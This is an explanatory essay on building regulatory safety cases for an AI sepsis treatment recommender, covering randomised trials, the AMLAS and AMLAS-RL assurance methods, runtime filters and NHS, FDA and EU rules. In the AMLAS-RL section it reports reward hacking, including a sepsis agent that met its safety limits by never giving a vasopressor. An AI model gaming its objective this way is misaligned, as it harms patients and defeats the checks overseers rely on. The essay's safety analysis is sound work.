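An observational study, however large, is not enough to establish that a system benefits patients. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System alerts staff to possible sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of the system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, as rare prospective evidence. Mortality in that study was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The prompt response may have lowered mortality, but clinicians may also respond faster when sepsis is obvious and easy to treat. Randomly assigning which patients get the software removes this confounding.

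The AI Clinician's developers estimate that it could reduce sepsis mortality by 10% in relative terms. At the 22.5% mortality in its training data, that means a fall to 20.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 5{,}200$$

patients, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two mortality rates. That makes about 10,400 in total, ten times the size of the trial by Peake and colleagues. If doctors followed the advice only half the time and the benefit halved with it, the trial would need about 42,000. These figures may also be too low, because a doctor who has learned from the software's advice may apply it to patients in the control group. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole units instead of individual patients, but they then need still more patients.

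A trial of this kind can also reveal harm from software that gives correct information. Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to usual care or an alert telling clinicians that the patient's kidneys were failing. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, so the alert made no difference overall. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care.

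Only 765 patients came from those two hospitals, and a difference between subgroups of a trial can be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, since the changes in care after the alerts did not seem to account for the deaths. If the harm was real, shadow mode would not have exposed it, because it would have come from how staff in particular hospitals responded to an accurate message. Both trusts chosen for XP1 and XP2 run large London teaching hospitals, so a sepsis trial that recruited only there could miss the same kind of harm.

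## Putting the evidence into a safety case that regulators can judge

A regulator judging the AI Clinician today would have a table of hazards from one team, counts of unsafe decisions from another, survival estimates on a scale nobody has explained, and an experiment in which doctors missed some dangerous advice. These results support different claims, and some concern different versions of the software. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives developers a standard set of claims to which they can attach such evidence, and divides the work into six stages.

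### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The machine-learning component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it, in a stated setting | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its setting and the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model meets those requirements in measurable form | Numerical requirements for performance and robustness; expert review or simulation to confirm that they keep the original intent |
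| 3. Data management | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Data requirements with a justification; three separate datasets; a log of how the developers made them; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | A log of design choices; results on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Tests, mathematical proofs or both; a log showing that the work was independent |
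| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements inside the working system | Tests in realistic scenarios; a log of expected errors; monitoring during use |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence as the full output of the assurance process. Verification provides the main direct evidence that a model meets a safety requirement. The documents on data and training make that evidence more credible, but even excellent data can't guarantee a safe model.

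The argument starts from the assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct. Under AMLAS, this has to be proved in the safety case for the wider system, which in sepsis would include the staff, monitors and infusion pumps. The assumption is easier to accept for a car, which everyone agrees should avoid pedestrians, than for sepsis treatment, where doctors disagree about whether a MAP of 54 needs treatment in a patient who is otherwise well. Developers could therefore complete all six AMLAS stages correctly and still enforce a rule that doesn't match the hazard.

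Hawkins and colleagues also want the requirements to state how much risk is acceptable. Developers can base the limit on existing standards, the views of experts and users, or the performance of the current system. They should decide at this stage how much to rely on people to catch errors, taking automation bias into account. A developer who counts on doctors to reject bad advice can justify a looser requirement for the model, but then needs evidence that doctors do reject it.

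*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the method that puts more emphasis on what happens after installation. Developers list their assumptions about the equipment and the setting, check them on site, and keep monitoring the software and the organisation around it. The paper gives the example of a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis. Once the system was in clinical use, staff encountered a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the software classified a cancer correctly but did not mark enough of the tissue.

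### What the sepsis work covered

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, but say they did not address data management or deployment testing. Their study is strongest on scoping and safety requirements, which Paterson and colleagues call a significant challenge in this case. Clinicians, software developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments were unsafe and how the agent could contribute to them.

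AMLAS requires developers to specify robustness, which is how well a model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, such as readings from a failing sensor. Festor and colleagues varied their blood pressure cut-offs, which tests the definition of the scenarios but not the agent's response to a false reading. They also set no maximum rate of unsafe decisions, so the acceptance limit was that the agent make fewer of them than clinicians did.

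Retraining with the reward penalty is part of model learning. The later count of unsafe decisions can't serve as verification because it used the training data. The test patients that Jia and colleagues reused are also only internal test data in AMLAS terms. Verification data must stay hidden from the developers, and the people collecting the data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

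This is hard to arrange with MIMIC-III, because the database is public and most developers of sepsis recommenders have already worked with it. An independent team would need records from another hospital that the developers have never seen.

For data management, Festor and colleagues refer readers to the original 2018 study. That study describes its data in detail, but AMLAS requires developers to decide what the data must be like and then check whether they are. It names four properties to specify. For a sepsis recommender, the requirements might be:

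- **Relevance:** the records come from hospitals like the one that will use the software, or the developers explain why differences in patients, equipment and treatment policy don't matter.
- **Completeness:** clinicians gave each dose that the agent may recommend often enough, in each kind of patient, to estimate its effect.
- **Accuracy:** the dataset pairs each dose with measurements from before that dose.
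- **Balance:** dying patients, and fairly well patients whom doctors chose not to treat, don't dominate what the agent learns about low blood pressure.

The 2018 data would probably fail the completeness requirement, because in many states clinicians had rarely given the recommended treatment. The accuracy requirement would have exposed the timing error that Tang's team found in most sepsis studies. Data management is a serious omission because both problems affect everything developers later conclude from the data.

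It was reasonable to postpone deployment testing. Under AMLAS, shadow mode counts as one form of deployment testing, so the planned XP1 study would provide evidence for that stage if the team published the results.

### Requirements for sequences of decisions

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, but a dose has no known correct answer. They expected RL developers to benefit most from the guidance on safety requirements and data management. The AI Clinician study left out data management. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed RL as future work, while Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted AMLAS for RL, as AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

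Their main change concerns the safety requirements. Because an agent's actions affect the states it later encounters, Imrie and colleagues argue that developers should assess sequences of steps, not just single pairs of state and action. In sepsis, scenario A (untreated low blood pressure) covers a single time step, so it counts a patient as untreated even just after a litre of fluid. A requirement for two consecutive hours could avoid this. With *v* for the vasopressor dose and *f* for the millilitres of fluid given in an hour, it might count treatment as unsafe at hour *t* only if

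$$\text{MAP}_{t-1}<55,\quad \text{MAP}_t<55,\quad v_{t-1}=v_t=0,\quad f_{t-1}+f_t\le 40$$

The patient who has just had a litre no longer counts as untreated, but a patient who gets nothing for two hours does. (The two-hour period is only an illustration, and doctors might well want a shorter one.)

The other large change is in data management. An RL agent usually generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. Instead, developers following AMLAS-RL write a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The training plan covers the choice of simulator and how each practice run starts and ends. The four data properties still apply, but mostly to the simulator, which must behave like the real environment and cover enough of it.

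Developers following AMLAS-RL also record the reward function and look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through unintended behaviour. Fang and colleagues' agent, which met its safety limits by never giving a vasopressor, was a clinical example of much the same problem.

### A vehicle that passes on average

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

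| | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | At least 60% | At most 20 on any trip | At most 10% |
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every test with random starting positions. When the verification team placed it close to the obstacle, it failed two of the three requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to return to an earlier stage. This is a good reason to use targeted tests, since a sepsis agent could likewise perform well overall but badly in patients whose blood pressure is already dangerously low.

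The example also shows that a test can easily miss the requirement it is meant to check. The vehicle must not exceed 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report only an average. An average of 15.9 is compatible with many trips well above 20, so the vehicle may have failed this requirement from the start. The success rate is also uncertain. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%. The vehicle would have needed about 626 successes to show with 95% confidence that its true rate exceeds 60%.

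The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour and used software to calculate whether it met the requirements. The results agreed with the random tests. However, the printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision on at least 60% of trips. The printed reward also subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle ten extra points for a crash. The vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle, so these are presumably misprints rather than errors in the software. A mathematical proof can show that a system meets a safety requirement only if the formula expresses that requirement correctly, which is why AMLAS requires developers to justify the translation.

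### What records cannot supply

Imrie and colleagues say that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, because the vehicle exists only in simulation. Developers of a sepsis agent have no simulator that is nearly as accurate, and with offline RL they have no other way to run the agent and observe the results.

This limits the targeted tests most. The verification team could start the vehicle near the obstacle 250 times, but developers cannot put patients into shock to test an agent. They can select recorded patients whose MAP fell below 55, but the next measurement in each record reflects the treatment clinicians gave. Developers can therefore easily count how often clinicians met the two-hour requirement above, but they have no exact equivalent of that count for an agent whose advice nobody followed.

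The vehicle's developers can let it practise in any situation that it handles badly, but an offline agent can learn only from the situations that the hospital recorded. The fixed dataset therefore remains essential for sepsis, and the original AMLAS data requirements are more useful there than the new training plan.

The hidden verification plan applies easily to treatment recommenders, as does the advice to write requirements for sequences, even if developers can't fully test them until doctors use the software. But the vehicle drives itself, whereas a doctor decides whether to follow the recommender's advice. Imrie and colleagues note that an agent's requirements depend on how much control it has, but their example includes no human decision-maker, so it offers no model for the part of the safety argument about the doctor.

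### A worked argument on low blood pressure

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the recommender does not leave severe low blood pressure untreated. The wording already needs repair, because software that only gives advice can't treat anyone. A more precise claim would be that, in adults with sepsis who are receiving full active care in a named unit, the recommender never advises withholding both treatments while MAP is below 55, and alerts staff in time for them to act. The developer can divide this into smaller claims:

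| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule matches the hazard | Review by doctors and nurses from several hospitals; careful study of patients' outcomes | Nobody knows how often doctors were wrong to leave such pressure untreated |
| The software has the patient's current blood pressure | Shadow mode; tests with late, false and swapped readings | Faults that nobody thought of testing |
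| It never displays advice to withhold both treatments below the cut-off | A check of every combination of pressure and dose | Very little, if the reading is right |
| The alert doesn't lead staff to overtreat | Tests with correct and false alerts | Nobody appears to have tested this alert |
| Staff respond in time | A simulated ward, then supervised use | Behaviour at night, under pressure and after many false alerts |
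| Patients do at least as well as under usual care | A randomised trial | No published trial of an RL recommender for sepsis |

The claim about the display is the easiest to support. A runtime filter can block the forbidden advice and show an alert that leaves the dose to the doctor. If the software stores blood pressure in whole numbers from 20 to 54 and can recommend 25 pairs of doses, a computer can quickly check all 875 combinations. The developer also has to specify what happens when the reading is missing. Displaying no dose and explaining why would be safer than using the last known value.

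This part of the argument does not depend on an estimate of survival or an assumption about how the agent learned. It would still hold if the developer retrained the agent, as long as the filter stayed the same. Without a filter, the claim would be false even for the retrained AI Clinician.

Evidence about live readings takes longer to collect. In the AI Clinician's data, MAP was below 55 at about 3% of decision points, so a shadow study that produced 720 hourly recommendations would contain about 21 such points. If the software had the right reading at all 21, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%, or higher if the points came from only a few patients. The developer would do better to add tests that need no patients and deliberately feed the software wrong readings.

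The claims about staff are the weakest. Festor and colleagues' later experiment tested whether doctors stop extreme advice, which is different from responding to an alert. A stricter rule, such as the two-hour requirement, would reduce the false alerts that lead staff to ignore the software, but it would also delay some necessary ones. The developer has to work out this trade-off with the people who will receive the alerts.

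Good patient outcomes in a trial would not be enough by themselves either, because severe untreated low blood pressure might be too rare in the trial to affect the average outcome. The developer needs the trial to detect unexpected harm and the other evidence to show that this hazard is controlled. The finished argument would still not cover overdoses, sudden dose changes or fluid in the lungs, each of which needs its own branch of the safety case.

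### Safety cases that hide the danger

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger but was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer.

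Jia and colleagues also leave many branches of their sepsis argument open, but they mark them, so a reader can see what is missing. The greater risk is that busy hospital staff will later receive a thick file and read only the top-level claim. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, so it could easily become the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has a more basic objection. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argues that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather engineers tried to show that it is unsafe. The sepsis studies give her argument some support. Jia and colleagues judged their requirement met only after seeing the result, and Festor and colleagues stressed the fall in unsafe decisions more than the many that remained.

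In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues reviewed safety-case practice in six British industries. They accept that safety cases have at times encouraged a tick-box approach, and warn that healthcare has less experience of systematic safety management than those industries. They therefore think healthcare organisations should use safety cases mainly to set out the risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that a system is acceptably safe.

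This is a sensible reply, but someone still has to decide whether the hospital may use the software, and a document that only describes risks doesn't settle that. AMLAS offers a better defence against confirmation bias by giving verification to an independent team that tries to make the model fail. A developer could go further and pay a second team to argue the opposite claim. For the retrained AI Clinician without a filter, that team could use Festor and colleagues' figures to write a strong case that the software leaves severe low blood pressure untreated.

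It is also unclear how much AMLAS improves safety. Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, cars and aircraft, but these mainly show that teams can carry out the process. The researchers are still evaluating whether it produces clear safety cases. They also admit that machine-learning developers tend to focus on the technology and neglect the system around it, and recommend combining AMLAS with guidance for the whole system.

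### NHS rules

In England, two NHS standards already cover this kind of software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risk in proportion to the product, keep safety documents, including a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital must assess the risks of deployment itself rather than simply adopt the manufacturer's assessment. This division suits a treatment recommender because the developer can test the filter, but only the hospital can find out whether its night staff respond to the alert.

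Sources disagree about the legal force of the standards. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. According to the 2026 review, health bodies have only the weaker duty to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can impose a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers.

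NHS England is revising both standards. Its consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In 11 focus groups before the consultation, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported keeping the requirements mandatory but said the standards did not cover AI adequately. They also said enforcement was too weak and wanted better monitoring after installation.

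The NHS England questionnaire asks whether guidance should extend to AI, whether riskier products should face more requirements, and whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. The last question matters here because, if the revised standards excluded medical devices, a recommender that counts as one could fall outside the rules that require a hospital to assess its own risks.

NHS England has also published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which helps developers apply AMLAS in healthcare but does not make AMLAS compulsory.

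### Medical-device and AI rules

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after sale. It ranks safer design as the first choice of control, followed by protective measures, then warnings or training. A manufacturer who relies on the doctor to notice a bad dose is therefore using one of the weaker kinds of control when a filter might be available. Under the standard, manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

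In the United States, the first question is whether the software counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The AI Clinician would have difficulty meeting this condition, because a doctor can see the patient's data but can't follow how thousands of past transitions led to one dose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. If the software is a device, the FDA can require clinical data before it reaches the market.

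US law also lets a manufacturer get planned changes to a device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each change, its risks, and how the manufacturer will test the result. This would suit a recommender that needs retraining for new hospitals. The plan could require each retrained version to pass the same test, based on a count of unsafe scenarios, on fresh data before any doctor sees its advice.

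The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could kill. Software that recommends vasopressor doses would probably fall into class III, the highest, for which manufacturers normally have to run a clinical investigation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will add requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems, including medical devices that need outside assessment.

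The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, runs a more exploratory programme called the AI Airlock, in which developers and regulators work out what evidence an AI device needs. Taking part does not mean a product is approved.

| Rules | Hazards | Constraints on the software | Clinical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Yes | Risk controls that the manufacturer chooses | No general requirement |
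| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Yes, from manufacturer and hospital | Risk controls in no fixed form | No general requirement |
| FDA exemption for decision support | No | The doctor must be able to review the basis of the advice | No |
| FDA plans for later changes | Risks of each change | Limits on the changes and tests for them | Depends on the change |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Risk controls | Yes, through clinical evaluation |
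| EU AI Act | Yes | Human oversight, accuracy and robustness | No general requirement |
| AI Airlock | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project |

None of these rules sets a blood pressure below which a recommender must not advise withholding treatment, or a maximum rate of unsafe recommendations. Regulators therefore have to judge limits that the developers chose. They can do this only if the safety case gives the reasons for each limit, identifies which patients it leaves out, and reports how often the software still violates it.
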